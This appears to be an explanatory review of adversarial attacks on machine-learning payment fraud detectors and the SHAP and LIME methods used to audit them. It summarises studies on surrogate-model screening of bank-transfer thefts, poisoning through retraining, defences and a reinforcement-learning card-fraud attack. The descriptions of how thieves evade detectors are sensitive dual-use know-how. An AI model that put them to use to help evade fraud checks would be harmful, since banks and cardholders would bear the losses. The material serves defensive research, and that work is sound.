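# Adversarial attacks on financial fraud detection and the explanation methods used to audit them

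## How payments are scored for fraud, and what attacks and explanations are

Payment fraud detection means picking out the few payments that a thief makes or tricks a customer into making. Banks, card networks and payment companies do much of it with machine-learning models, which learn from past payments marked fraudulent or genuine. The models then give each new payment a fraud score, a number for how likely it is to be fraudulent. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, payment fraud in the European Economic Area came to €4.2 billion in 2024. Cards accounted for €1.3 billion of that, or 0.033% of card spending.

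Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people manipulate a model's input to make the model err. In payments, the attacker is a fraudster who wants a stolen card to keep working. Explainable AI is a separate field that tries to show why a model gave a particular output. Banks use two of its methods, SHAP and LIME, to audit fraud models and to help the staff who review flagged payments. The two fields now overlap because some researchers propose to catch attacks by inspecting the explanations, which can work only if the explanations are reliable.

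### One card payment, from request to decision

When someone enters a card number in an online shop to buy a €600 camera, the request travels over the card network to the company that issued the card, which must answer while the buyer waits. Stripe, a payment company that also runs card programmes for other businesses, gives the issuer's system two seconds to respond before a preset default approves or declines the payment (*Issuing real-time authorizations*). Increase, a competing platform, allows four seconds (*Real-time decisions*).

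The fraud model gets part of that time. Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Solution Space*, describe what they call a representative system at an unnamed European retail bank, which has 200 milliseconds to prepare the features, compute the score and produce an explanation. Stripe's fraud product, Radar, takes under 100 milliseconds, according to Stripe's *How we built it*. In 2024, Mastercard gave a figure of under 50 milliseconds for the step that refines its risk score. Visa's *Risk Essentials* gives about one millisecond for evaluating more than 500 attributes. These figures show that there is little time for slow computations. The companies' figures are self-reported and cover different parts of the work, so they can't be used to rank the products.

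The request carries the raw features of the payment: the amount, the time, the merchant and its category, whether the card is physically present, and the device. The first checks need only these features. *Credit card fraud detection system*, in the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, describes a layered design in which the terminal and the issuer's server check the PIN (where the card has a chip), the number of attempts, the card's status, the balance and the spending limit. Next come blocking rules, which investigators write by hand as if-then statements. For example, one rule in the handbook denies any internet purchase from an unsecured website. Blocking rules don't use historical records, and they must almost never be wrong because they decline payments outright.

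Whether a €600 camera purchase is suspicious depends on whose card it is, so the system now looks up aggregated features, which are figures computed from past payments of the card, the customer or the merchant. The practice model in the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-free metrics* has fifteen features, and only three of them (the amount, and whether it is night or a weekend) come from the current payment. Six give the customer's number of payments and average amount over the past one, seven and thirty days. The other six give the terminal's number of payments and past fraud rate over the same windows. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) uses a card model that includes two past fraud rates, one for the merchant and one for the merchant's whole category, so that an unfamiliar shop still gets a sensible starting value. A thief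 cannot work out any of these aggregated features from the card number.

Adding up a month of history during a payment would take too long. Stripe's *Shepherd* describes one solution, in which a background process updates subtotals as payments come in and stores them where the scoring system can fetch them. The system then has only a few numbers to combine when it scores a new payment. Stripe's engineers found that 99% of updates to stored features took 150 milliseconds or less to reflect a new event. At that speed, a burst of purchases on one card changes the features of the next purchase almost immediately.

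Scoring rules and a model then each score the payment using the combined list of features. The scoring rules are also handwritten; the handbook's example assigns a score of 0.95 when the previous payment took place on another continent less than an hour earlier. The model weighs all the features together and returns its own score, and a threshold converts the score into an action. The bank that Mestre and colleagues describe lets payments under the threshold through. It either blocks payments over the threshold automatically or queues them for a human analyst, depending on the model's confidence and the payment's value. Stripe's *AI for fraud detection* describes another option, in which the business asks the buyer to prove their identity with an additional authentication step and lets the payment through if they succeed.

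Systems differ in when the model scores a payment. In the handbook's design, the terminal checks and blocking rules alone decide whether the purchase goes through, and the model scores it moments later, in time to block the card before the next purchase. The thief gets the camera even if the model correctly flags the fraud, but a successful attack lets the thief keep using the card. Stripe's model runs before the payment is complete, so it can block the camera purchase too. An experiment that counts "frauds accepted" therefore measures something different in each design.

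### The model and the data it learns from

Many fraud models are gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests on the features (is the amount above €500, is the device new) that ends in a number. Boosting builds trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. The bank model in the report by Mestre and colleagues has 250 trees, each at most six tests deep. Trees can use amounts, counts and yes-or-no flags together without rescaling, and successive tests along a branch can capture combinations, such as a high amount from a new device.

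Stripe states that boosted trees perform particularly well on structured transaction data. This is a vendor's general remark, and Stripe's attempt to do without them is better evidence. Until 2022, its Radar system paired a neural network with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. The engineers found that removing XGBoost without other changes would have reduced recall, the share of frauds that the model flags, by 1.5%, which they judged unacceptable. They later removed it after redesigning the network to make up the difference, and training time fell by over 85% to less than two hours. Trees are therefore a strong default, though a large company with a lot of data can replace them. The choice of model also affects attacks, because an attacker can follow the slope of a neural network's score but not that of a tree model's score, which moves in jumps.

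Fraud is rare because nearly everyone who pays with a card is its owner. The EBA and ECB put the share of fraudulent card payments, by number, at 0.014% in the second half of 2024, or about one in 7,000. Stripe, which processes online payments, has roughly one in 1,000, and Mestre and colleagues give 0.08%. Research data often contain far more fraud. The share is 1.83% in the card case of *Decomposing Global AUC* and about 0.66% in the simulated week on which the handbook tests its models. A result that holds at 1.83% may well not hold at 0.014%, where genuine payments outnumber frauds so heavily that even a very small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

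Fraud labels come late because nobody can confirm at the moment of payment whether it is fraudulent. Investigators label the payments that raised an alert by telephoning the cardholders, but a team can check only a few alerts a day. A fraud that raised no alert stays in the records as an example of a genuine payment until the cardholder notices it on a statement and complains. The handbook's experiments imitate this delay by leaving a week between the training data and the test data.

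Payment patterns shift as customers change their habits and fraudsters change their methods. Researchers call this concept drift. A merchant that is high-risk today may be harmless soon after, so banks retrain their models on newer data. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) gives the expense of frequent retraining as a reason to want a model that withstands attacks.

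### Why accuracy misleads

A confusion matrix is a table that compares a model's decisions with the actual outcomes. The one below applies the rates that Mestre and colleagues report (0.08% fraud, recall 0.83, precision 0.71) to a million payments, assuming fraud is as rare in their test data as in the bank's traffic.

| | Model flags it | Model passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 664 | 136 | 800 |
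| Genuine | 271 | 998,929 | 999,200 |

Accuracy is the share of all payments that the model classifies correctly, here 99.96%. A program that approved every payment would score 99.92%. If an attack got half of the 664 detected frauds past the model, accuracy would fall to 99.93%. Most people would attribute that change to noise, but the bank would lose money on 332 more frauds.

The damage shows up in recall and precision. Recall is the share of frauds that the model flags, 664 of 800, and the attack cuts it from 83% to 41.5%. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, 664 of 935. It matters to the analysts who review flagged payments and to the customers whose legitimate payments fail. When fraud is rare, precision can be low even if the model wrongly blocks very few legitimate payments. Stripe reports that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of them. If one payment in 1,000 is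 fraudulent, that is about one wrongly blocked payment for every fraudulent one, so the precision of Radar's blocks could not be much above 50% even if it caught every fraud.

Both measures depend on where the bank sets its threshold. A lower threshold catches more fraud but annoys more customers. To compare models over all thresholds, researchers long used the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate, the share of genuine payments that the model flags. The area under the curve is the chance that a random fraud gets a higher score than a random genuine payment. The Fraud Detection Handbook notes that staff can check only about 0.1% of payments by hand, so nearly all of the curve describes thresholds that no bank could use. The handbook compares two decision trees on the same simulated data, one with unlimited depth and one only two tests deep. The unlimited tree had a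 larger area under the ROC curve (0.788 against 0.763) but scored much lower on a measure that concentrates on the top of the ranking (0.309 against 0.496).

That measure is average precision, the usual way to compute PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall. With the thresholds taken from high to low, and R and P standing for recall and precision at each, it is

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

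The handbook gives an example with ten payments, two of them fraudulent. The model scores the frauds at 0.9 and 0.35, and two genuine payments fall between them at 0.45 and 0.4. When the payments are ranked from highest to lowest score, the first is a fraud, so recall rises from 0 to 0.5 at a precision of 1. The next two are genuine, so recall stays the same and they add nothing to average precision. The fourth is the second fraud, which raises recall to 1 at a precision of 2/4. Average precision is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

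A random ranking has an expected PR-AUC equal to the fraud rate, which is 0.2 in this toy case and 0.0008 at the bank. A PR-AUC of 0.4 is therefore mediocre on one dataset and excellent on another, so comparing two PR-AUCs requires knowing the fraud rate in each dataset.

### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone deliberately designs so that a model misclassifies it. The thief with the card number could create one by changing the amount, time or merchant of a purchase so that the model scores it as genuine and the thief still makes money.

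Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, sort attacks by what the attacker wants, knows and can do. An evasion attack gets a fraudulent payment past a model the bank has already trained. A poisoning attack corrupts the data used to train or retrain the model, for instance so that payments with a certain hidden mark always pass. An inference attack extracts information about the training data. Lunghi and colleagues consider evasion the main danger to fraud detection, because fraudsters have no access to the training set and would struggle to inject enough payments to matter. At a bank with 4.2 million card payments a day, the figure Mestre and colleagues give, a thousand planted payments would be about 0.02% of one day's data. But retraining can give the most recent data disproportionate influence, which Lunghi and colleagues acknowledge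 may make poisoning easier than the volumes suggest.

Attacks fall into three levels according to how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's full structure and all its learned parameters. The attacker can then use optimisation to find the smallest change to the input that moves the score across the threshold, measured by either the number of features altered or the total size of the alteration. If the model has a usable gradient, a few steps along it are often enough. Few fraudsters will ever have this much knowledge, though a dishonest employee might. Testers use the white-box case because it shows the worst that could happen.

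A black-box attacker knows the model only through its decisions, though some attacks described as black-box also require the model's numerical scores. A person at a checkout page sees only "approved" or "declined", so an attack that needs scores works there only if those scores leak. A grey-box attacker has partial inside knowledge, such as the list of features but not the model, or part of the training data. Because the term covers such different cases, the result of a grey-box experiment is hard to interpret without knowing exactly what the researchers gave the attacker.

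An attacker with limited knowledge of the target can build a surrogate model, a model of their own that imitates it. They train the surrogate on examples with outcomes, taken from the target's answers or from similar data. They can then run a white-box attack against the surrogate without risk, as often as they like, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the real target. The method relies on transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made against one model to fool another. Two models that learned the same task from similar data tend to draw the line between fraud and non-fraud in similar places, so they tend to share some mistakes. Experiments are needed to show how many mistakes different kinds of model share, such as a neural network and a set of boosted trees.

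A mimicry attack is cruder and needs no surrogate. The attacker imitates normal behaviour and hopes to avoid detection. The idea comes from research on detecting intrusions into computer systems.

The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. It helps against the kinds of attack in the training data, but Lunghi and colleagues call it highly incomplete, because protection against one type of alteration typically does not extend to other types, and because robustness usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. For a bank, that means more false alarms and missed frauds every day, even if nobody attacks the model. A defence should also be tested against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Without that test, a defence that stops only attackers who are unaware of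 it will seem more effective than it is.

### How a payment differs from a picture

Most of these ideas come from image recognition, where an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph very slightly so that a model mistakes one object for another. The attacker can alter every pixel, query the model thousands of times for free, and see each answer immediately. The only firm limit is that a person looking at the picture should not notice the change.

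Almost none of this applies to payments with a stolen card. The thief chooses the amount, time and shop, but cannot change the cardholder's average spending last month and usually doesn't know the shop's past fraud rate. The altered record must also be feasible, meaning that it could exist as a valid payment. Its amount cannot be negative, for example. Aggregated features make feasibility harder to achieve. A lower seven-day average might reduce the fraud score, but there may be no purchase the thief could make that would bring the average down to the required value without changing other features.

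Attempts are also expensive, because each may use up a card that cost money to steal or buy. An approval is weak evidence that an attack has worked, since an investigator may review the payment an hour later and block the card. The same purchase gets different scores on different cards because their histories differ, which makes the results harder to interpret, and the bank may retrain the model before the attacker has finished studying it. Lunghi and colleagues observe that most of these obstacles shrink as the supply of cards grows. With an unlimited supply, an attacker could use each card once while probing and never worry about delayed blocks. They leave open how many cards an attacker would need to pose a realistic threat.

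Unlike attackers who alter images, fraudsters don't have to keep their changes small or subtle, because no human looks at most payments. The altered purchase can look nothing like the one the fraudster first planned, as long as it is approved and still makes money. Image research uses measures of success that reward tiny alterations, but the size of the change matters little to a bank. Banks care more about how much fraudulent money gets through and how many cards the attacker has blocked in the process.

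In 2023, Lunghi and colleagues found few works on attacks against fraud detection, and Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues still described credit card fraud as a largely overlooked target in *FRAUD-RLA* (2025). Confidentiality is part of the reason for the lack of research, since banks seldom share payment data or results.

### LIME and SHAP

A model of 250 trees outputs a score without explaining it. Analysts want to know why the model flagged a payment, and engineers want to know whether it relies on features it shouldn't. Stripe, for example, built an internal table of the features that most raised or lowered a payment's score, which its engineers use to debug support cases. Such tables are feature attributions, explanations that assign each feature a share of the model's output.

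LIME estimates each feature's share of the score by imitating the model's behaviour around one payment. It makes many randomly altered copies of the payment, for example with a lower amount or a different hour, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple model to the resulting scores, typically a weighted sum of the features, giving more weight to the copies that resemble the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. A large positive weight on the amount means that, for payments similar to this one, higher amounts go with higher scores. The literature often calls this simple model a "local surrogate", which is different from an attacker's copy of the whole system. Because the copies are random, a second run may give different weights. Some copies will also be payments that could never occur, and the model's scores for those mean very little.

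SHAP is based on a problem in cooperative game theory, in which several players earn a sum together and must divide it fairly. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley's solution is to add the players one at a time, credit each with the resulting increase in the sum, and average each player's credit over every possible order of joining. SHAP treats the features as the players and the score as the sum.

Take a model with two features. The fraud score is 0.02 with neither feature, 0.10 with a high amount alone, 0.06 with a new device alone, and 0.40 with both. Two features can arrive in two orders:

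| Order of arrival | Credit to the amount | Credit to the device |
|---|---|---|
| Amount, then device | 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 |
| Device, then amount | 0.40 − 0.06 = 0.34 | 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The amount gets 0.21 and the device 0.17. Together they make 0.38, exactly the rise from 0.02 to 0.40. SHAP attributions always add up in this way, which is a large part of their appeal to auditors. For n features, with v(S) for the score when only the features in the set S are present, the general formula for the share of feature i is

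φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i. With 87 features there are about 1.5 × 10²⁶ sets, so practical programs either exploit the structure of trees to get the answer by a shortcut or estimate it from a sample.

If the purchase were small, the score would fall from 0.40 to 0.06, a drop of 0.34, which is more than the 0.21 that SHAP attributes to the amount. Alone, the amount raises the score by only 0.08 and the other feature by 0.04. Their combination adds another 0.26, which SHAP splits equally between them. An analyst who reads the attribution as a forecast would underestimate how much changing the amount alone would lower the score, and so would anyone using SHAP to guess which feature an attacker will change.

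A model needs a value for every feature, so to score a payment without some of them, SHAP programs fill in values from a set of background payments and average the scores. Changing the background payments changes the attributions, even for the same payment and model. By default, many programs for boosted trees divide up the log-odds of fraud rather than the probability, so the attributions do not add up to the score on the analyst's screen.

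An auditor will want to know the fidelity of any such explanation, which is how closely it matches what the model does, and its stability, which is how little it changes between runs or between near-identical payments. Mestre and colleagues rate SHAP at 5 out of 5 for fidelity and LIME at 4, and recommend SHAP for every payment at their bank partly because its output is stable and reproducible. They took those ratings from a synthesis of earlier literature and adjusted them for fraud detection, but did not measure either property on the bank's model.

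## Attacks on bank transfers using a copy of the bank's model

An attacker who has built a surrogate model can test a fraud on it before trying it on the bank. Researchers at Politecnico di Milano studied how much this helps a thief who has taken over someone's online banking. *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) had tried a simpler mimicry attack. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) measured how many fraudulent transfers got past six detectors. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) let the thefts run for two months while the bank kept retraining its model on them. The 2020 and 2023 studies use transfers from 2012 to 2015, and a later thesis on the same data reversed their ranking of which models resist best.

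### Why an attacker can't edit the aggregated features

As with card payments, the attacker can choose a bank transfer's amount, recipient and time but cannot change the victim's past transactions. Paladini and colleagues began with 174 features, most of them aggregates such as the number of transfers to the same account in the past day. An algorithm from image recognition that adjusts these numbers freely often produces values that match no real transfer.

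Suppose a victim has made two transfers of €300 in the past seven days, and the algorithm finds that a theft would pass if the seven-day average were €250 and the seven-day total €600. After one more transfer of x euros, the average is (600 + x) / 3, so x has to be 150, which makes the total €750. No single transfer can produce both values, because the features are linked and the attacker can't remove the victim's earlier transfers from the window.

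Carminati and colleagues also tested an attacker without this obstacle, an insider who could write aggregated features straight into the bank's system. They used three standard algorithms to alter frauds until a neural network classified them as legitimate. The most successful algorithm fooled the network 99.3% of the time, but only 16.1% of its altered frauds also fooled a random forest (a model that combines the votes of many decision trees) trained on the same data and features. The attacks therefore transferred poorly even with edits that no customer could make. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, kept the image algorithms but locked the fields that an attacker can't change.

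### Rehearsing a transfer on the copy

The Milan method starts from the transfer instead of the features, so every candidate is a transfer that the account could make. The attacker trains a surrogate of the bank's model, which the researchers call the Oracle, on past bank transfers, and obtains the victim's recent history, for example through malware on the victim's device. For each planned theft, the attacker uses that history to compute the transfer's aggregated features and scores the transfer with the Oracle. The attacker sends the bank only the transfers that the Oracle classifies as legitimate.

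The 2020 study trained six detectors on four months of transfers and attacked them in the fifth. Each detector flagged the 1% of transfers with the highest scores, about as many as the bank's staff could check. The attacker planned 1,600 thefts in each of three ways, from many moderate transfers to a few large ones. The table gives results for a black-box attacker, whose copy of the bank's model was a random forest trained on older data. The ranges in the table cover all three plans.

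| Detector | Recall on ordinary synthetic frauds | Screened thefts that passed | Victims for whom the detector caught the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96.2% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
| XGBoost | 93.6% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
| Active learning | 89.7% | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| Neural network | 86.7% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| Logistic regression | 46.2% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| Banksealer | 11.5% | 75–95% | 6–26% |

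The active-learning detector combines a random forest with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns what normal transfers look like. The detector learns from analysts' verdicts on the transfers it ranks as most suspicious. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. The partner bank was using the Banksealer system at the time.

The attack's effect is clearest in the random forest, which caught 96% of ordinary synthetic frauds but only about 40% of the thefts the attacker had first screened with the copy. Banksealer's result is much weaker evidence, because that detector already missed nearly nine in ten ordinary frauds. For Banksealer, the researchers kept the bank analysts' settings, which mainly treated foreign transactions as suspicious, but they tuned the other five detectors to the data.

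Knowing the bank's feature list barely helped. Against the neural network, 85% to 93% of thefts passed with that knowledge, compared with 85% to 89% without it. When the attacker had full knowledge (the white-box case), every theft passed and no detector caught any attack. Full knowledge made the attacker safer but did not always bring in more money. With the few-large-transfers plan against the random forest, the white-box attacker stole €7.7 million and the black-box attacker €8.1 million, because the exact copy of the model filtered out more of the candidate transfers. Even so, Carminati and colleagues thought the risk of getting caught would deter a real black-box attacker if the bank used a random forest.

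### How an accepted fraud enters the next model

Carminati and colleagues suggested that the same method could poison a bank's training data, and Paladini and colleagues pursued the idea. When a theft raises no alert, the bank records it as a genuine transfer, so the attacker can introduce a mislabelled example without directly altering the training data or labels. At the next retraining, the model learns from the theft as an example of normal behaviour and gives similar transfers lower fraud scores. The decision boundary, which separates the combinations of features that the model flags from those it passes, moves outwards around the theft. A slightly larger theft may then go unflagged and join the training data too.

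An accepted theft also changes the victim's apparent habits as soon as it passes, without any retraining, because the bank computes aggregated features from past transfers that it believes to be genuine. The thief's account is no longer a new recipient, and the victim's average transfer is larger.

The experiment used two anonymised datasets from one Italian bank, with 583,920 legitimate transfers from 2012–13 and 470,950 from 2014–15. The researchers added synthetic frauds until fraud made up roughly 1% of each dataset. The later dataset also contained real frauds. *AdvBench*, Biarese's follow-up thesis from Milan, puts these at 0.124% of the 2014–15 data, so about one in eight frauds in that dataset was real.

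Six detectors were trained on the 2014–15 data. They were the same types as in the 2020 test, except that a support vector machine (SVM), which here separates the two classes with a flat boundary, replaced Banksealer. The bank retrained every week or every two weeks. The attacker's copy was an XGBoost model. A black-box attacker trained it on the 2012–13 data and knew nothing about the bank's system. A grey-box attacker had the same data and knew the features and the retraining schedule. A white-box attacker had the bank's own model. Each attacker followed a cautious, medium or greedy strategy against thirty randomly chosen victims, and the results for each combination were averaged over three runs. When a detector flagged a theft, the bank froze that victim's account.

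### What the attacker stole

Paladini and colleagues report that the detectors caught between 55% and 91% of attacks when the attacker had partial or no knowledge of the system, though the lowest value in their detailed results is 53%. Each percentage is the share of the thirty victims for whom the detector flagged at least one theft. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2023) cites the range as a black-box result, but the range also covers grey-box attacks.

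On average, the attacker still took between €41,995 and €388,342 in total from the thirty victims, or about €1,400 to €12,900 per victim. Losses were high despite the high detection rates because detection often came late. Against XGBoost, the greedy black-box attacker eventually lost access to 71% of the victims, but the median time to a detected theft was almost ten days, and the attacker took €264,530 in total.

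The copy rejected about nine in ten of the thefts the attacker considered. The bank's detectors then accepted between 49% and 83% of the rest. The copy was always an XGBoost model, so these figures show that thefts screened on one kind of model often get past another. Grey-box knowledge again brought no consistent benefit, except against the random forest. With full knowledge, the attacker was never caught and stole up to €1.03 million, with the highest total against the SVM.

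The detectors in this study raised unusually many false alarms. They wrongly flagged between 4% and 9% of genuine transfers, and only 12% to 21% of their alerts were for actual fraud. The researchers present this as a hard test for the attacker, which is fair because a bank that tolerated fewer false alarms would probably miss more of these thefts.

### Whether retraining caused the losses

The amount stolen grew by 21% to 128% a week on average, depending on the detector and strategy. Paladini and colleagues treat this growth as a sign of poisoning, but their experiment can't separate the effect of retraining from two other causes. The attacker raises the amounts each round by design, and accepted thefts immediately change the victims' histories. They didn't test a frozen model while letting the histories update, which would have isolated the effect of retraining.

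The available evidence suggests that retraining mattered less than the word "poisoning" implies. Weekly and fortnightly retraining gave similar results, except in the white-box attack on the neural network, where weekly retraining nearly doubled the losses. There were also very few poisoned records. Based on the reported poisoning rates, a black-box or grey-box attacker got between 55 and 114 thefts accepted, in a dataset of 475,767 transfers including about 4,850 correctly labelled frauds. The bank's system gives recent transfers more weight, but only a little over twice the weight of the oldest in the set. The experiment doesn't rule poisoning out, because a hundred thefts concentrated on thirty accounts could still shift the decision boundary around those accounts.

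Overall accuracy would hide such an attack if it happened, because 114 wrong answers in 475,767 would lower accuracy by only about 0.02 percentage points. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI security in finance, warns that overall accuracy can also hide slow injection into fraud models.

### Training on artificial frauds

As a defence, Paladini and colleagues propose a form of adversarial training that works for any kind of model. At each retraining, the bank first trains a provisional model in the usual way. It then makes altered copies of random genuine transfers. The copies keep the amount and time, which a careful thief would imitate, but change the recipient, connection and session, which a thief can't easily match. The bank computes the aggregated features of each copy and runs the provisional model on it. Copies that the model wrongly passes replace the originals in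 the training data with the label "fraud", and the bank trains the final model on the result.

The table below gives the effect on the amount stolen, averaged over the three strategies with fortnightly retraining.

| Detector | Stolen by a black-box attacker, no defence | Change with defence, black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | €186,700 | −99% | −100% | −76% |
| Random forest | €54,700 | −93% | −83% | −70% |
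| SVM | €290,800 | −91% | −86% | −73% |
| Logistic regression | €256,500 | −75% | −72% | −56% |
| Neural network | €266,800 | −57% | −65% | −35% |
| Active learning | €52,800 | −6% | −56% | −24% |

The defence helps mostly by blocking the first theft. The defended XGBoost model protected nearly every victim from black-box attacks and all of them from grey-box attacks. Once a theft got through, the defence was much less effective against later ones, and against some detectors the amount stolen each week grew faster than before. The white-box attacker was still almost never detected, but it found fewer thefts that would get past the detector.

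The defence worked poorly on the active-learning detector. With the cautious black-box strategy, losses rose by 31.89%, from €46,622 to €61,491, and with weekly retraining some losses rose by as much as 38.70%. The paper's introduction gives 31.89% as the smallest reduction, but the detailed results show that it is an increase. For the other detectors, the smallest reduction in losses in any black-box or grey-box test was about 45%.

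Some of these differences may be due to chance. The researchers also tested defences based on anomaly detection, which looks for unusual records and so tends to miss thefts that imitate the victim. They found no consistent benefit and attributed the swings in losses, which reached 46% for the random forest, to which victims the attacker drew by chance. Changes smaller than 46%, including the white-box results for the neural network and active learning, are therefore weak evidence of any effect. The cuts of 80% or more are far too large to explain this way.

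False positives rose by between 13.37% and 82.72%, depending on the model. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of genuine transfers, its false alarms would rise from 5,000 per 100,000 genuine transfers to between about 5,700 and 9,100. Paladini and colleagues call this trade-off low, partly because their main performance measure weights one missed fraud as heavily as roughly a hundred false alarms. A bank that pays analysts to check every alert, or that automatically stops flagged transfers, might weigh missed frauds against false alarms very differently.

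The test also favoured the defence, because the researchers tuned and evaluated it against the same attack method. They chose the number of artificial frauds for each model by measuring errors on thefts from their own earlier white-box attacks. The white-box attacker screened thefts with the defended model but did not change how it constructed them, and the researchers leave a fully adaptive attacker to future work. When they instead used standard adversarial training, with examples from an image-recognition attack, the neural network's black-box losses rose by 13%. Results for adversarial training on public datasets are not directly comparable, because those experiments give the attacker different powers.

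### Synthetic frauds and a view of the victim's account

Experts in banking fraud helped to design the synthetic frauds, but the rules used to generate them leave strong patterns. Biarese found that about 98% of legitimate transfers in the Milan data went to Italian accounts, compared with 33% to 39% of frauds. Genuine customers also made nearly all their transfers by day, while the frauds were spread more evenly over day and night. A detector can score well on such data by flagging transfers that go to foreign accounts or happen at odd hours. The simulated attacker avoids the second cue by copying the victim's hours. A detector trained on thousands of real frauds might pick up subtler signs and catch more of the attacker's thefts. It might equally catch fewer ordinary frauds, so it isn't clear in which direction the synthetic data bias the results.

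The test probably overstates how well the defence works, because the defended models trained on examples much like the test cases. The defence's artificial frauds and the attacker's thefts both combine plausible amounts and times with new recipients and connections. Neither the attack nor the defence covers hijacking, in which malware redirects a transfer that the victim makes from their own device. The connection then looks normal, so the defence loses one of its main clues.

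Assuming that the attacker can see the victim's past transactions is reasonable for bank transfers, because anyone who controls an online banking account can usually read them. The 2020 attack needed one month of history, typically 11 transfers for the more active customers, and excluded people with fewer than five transfers in the data. The 2023 attack is more demanding because the attacker has to keep watching the account for weeks. Card thieves can't see the victim's history, so *FRAUD-RLA* objects to the assumption for card fraud.

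The attacker also needs real bank transfers to train the copy, which both Milan teams consider a harder requirement to meet. In the experiments, these transfers came from the target bank itself, a year or two earlier, so even the "black-box" attacker knew how its customers behave. Neither study tested a copy trained on another bank's data, so the copy's success may not carry over to an attacker who can get only that data.

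The 2023 simulation also leaves out victims' reactions. The bank freezes an account only when the detector flags a theft, and customers never call the bank, even if they lose thousands of euros over two months. A single complaint would expose the thefts from that account, stop further losses and let the bank correct the labels before the next retraining. Leaving out complaints probably makes the study overstate both the losses and the poisoning.

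### What later experiments changed

In 2023, the random forest was one of the two detectors that lost the least money. Biarese ran the same attack on the same data with newly tuned models and got the opposite result. The greedy black-box attacker stole €3.77 million from the random forest and €3.81 million from XGBoost, but €158,959 from the neural network. The two simulations may differ in size, so comparing how the detectors ranked is more informative than comparing the totals.

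Tuning probably explains much of the reversal. Paladini and colleagues chose models by the measure that weights missed frauds about a hundred times as heavily as false alarms, and their random forest wrongly flagged 7% of genuine transfers. Biarese chose models by the F1 score, which gives precision and recall equal weight and so favours models that raise fewer alarms. Comparing how well different kinds of model resist attack therefore means little unless they flag similar shares of transfers. The 2020 study limited every detector to flagging 1% of transfers, so its ranking is the fairest of the three. It put the random forest ahead of XGBoost and the neural network.

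Biarese also tried gradient-based attacks, using a neural network as the copy. Against XGBoost and the random forest, these attacks usually stole far less than the original method, but the detectors almost never caught them. With a stricter copy, the attacker commits fewer thefts at lower risk, much as with the exact copy in 2020.

The Milan researchers drew their victims at random, but a thief with access to many accounts could choose which to attack. Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues (2023) tested this in *FRAUDability* on more than three million purchases from a real e-commerce platform, using a surrogate of a detector that analyses sequences of purchases. The detector missed between 92% and 98% of their crafted frauds. When they used a model to predict which customers' accounts the detector protected worst, and attacked only those, the amount stolen rose by 30%.

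## An attacker that learns from approved and declined card payments

The Milan attacks require past transfers to train a copy of the bank's model, and a view of the victim's account. Someone who buys a stolen card number usually has neither. FRAUD-RLA, an attack that Lunghi and colleagues published in February 2025, requires only the bank's decisions on the thief's own payments. A program submits a fraudulent payment, checks whether the bank approves it, and uses the result to choose the next one. When the program could not read or change any aggregated feature, it got 97% of 4,000 simulated frauds past a neural network but only 28% past a random forest.

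### What a card thief controls, knows and can't see

Lunghi and colleagues divide a payment's features into three groups, written x = (x_c, x_k, x_u). The thief chooses the controllable features x_c, such as the amount, and can see but not change the known features x_k, such as the card's brand. The unknown features x_u are mainly the aggregated ones. In the case of the €600 camera, the thief can pick a cheaper camera and see which company issued the card, but can't see that the cardholder has never spent more than €80 online or that several of the shop's payments last month were fraudulent.

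The attacker may know how the bank constructs its features but doesn't have the trained model. Real thieves seem to lack the cardholder's history. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier work in which most fraudsters' first payment with a newly stolen card seems unaffected by the cardholder's usual spending. That finding comes from a model of fraudsters' behaviour, tested on industrial data and included in Lunghi's doctoral thesis (2025).

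Every attempt is a fraudulent payment, and after a decline the thief usually can't use the card again. This limits the number of attempts, so the thief has to decide how many to use for trying new kinds of payment and how many for repeating a kind that already works. Researchers call this the exploration-exploitation trade-off. Ordinary black-box attacks don't account for it. They use a similar number of queries for every new attack, however much earlier attacks revealed.

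### Learning from each decision

Reinforcement learning is a method in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a reward for each action. In FRAUD-RLA, the program observes the known features of a card, chooses the controllable features of a payment, and receives a reward of 1 if the payment passes and 0 if it doesn't. If f equals 1 when the bank declines a payment and 0 when it approves one, the program tries to maximise

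Σ [1 − f(x_c, x_k, x_u)]

over a fixed number of attempts. It doesn't search for one perfect payment. It learns a range of promising values for each controllable feature and how those values go together, since a high amount may pass at a jeweller's but not at a bakery. The range shifts towards whatever the bank approves.

The results below are average success rates, the sum above divided by the number of attempts. They include the failures from the learning period, so the success rate at the end of a run can be much higher than the average.

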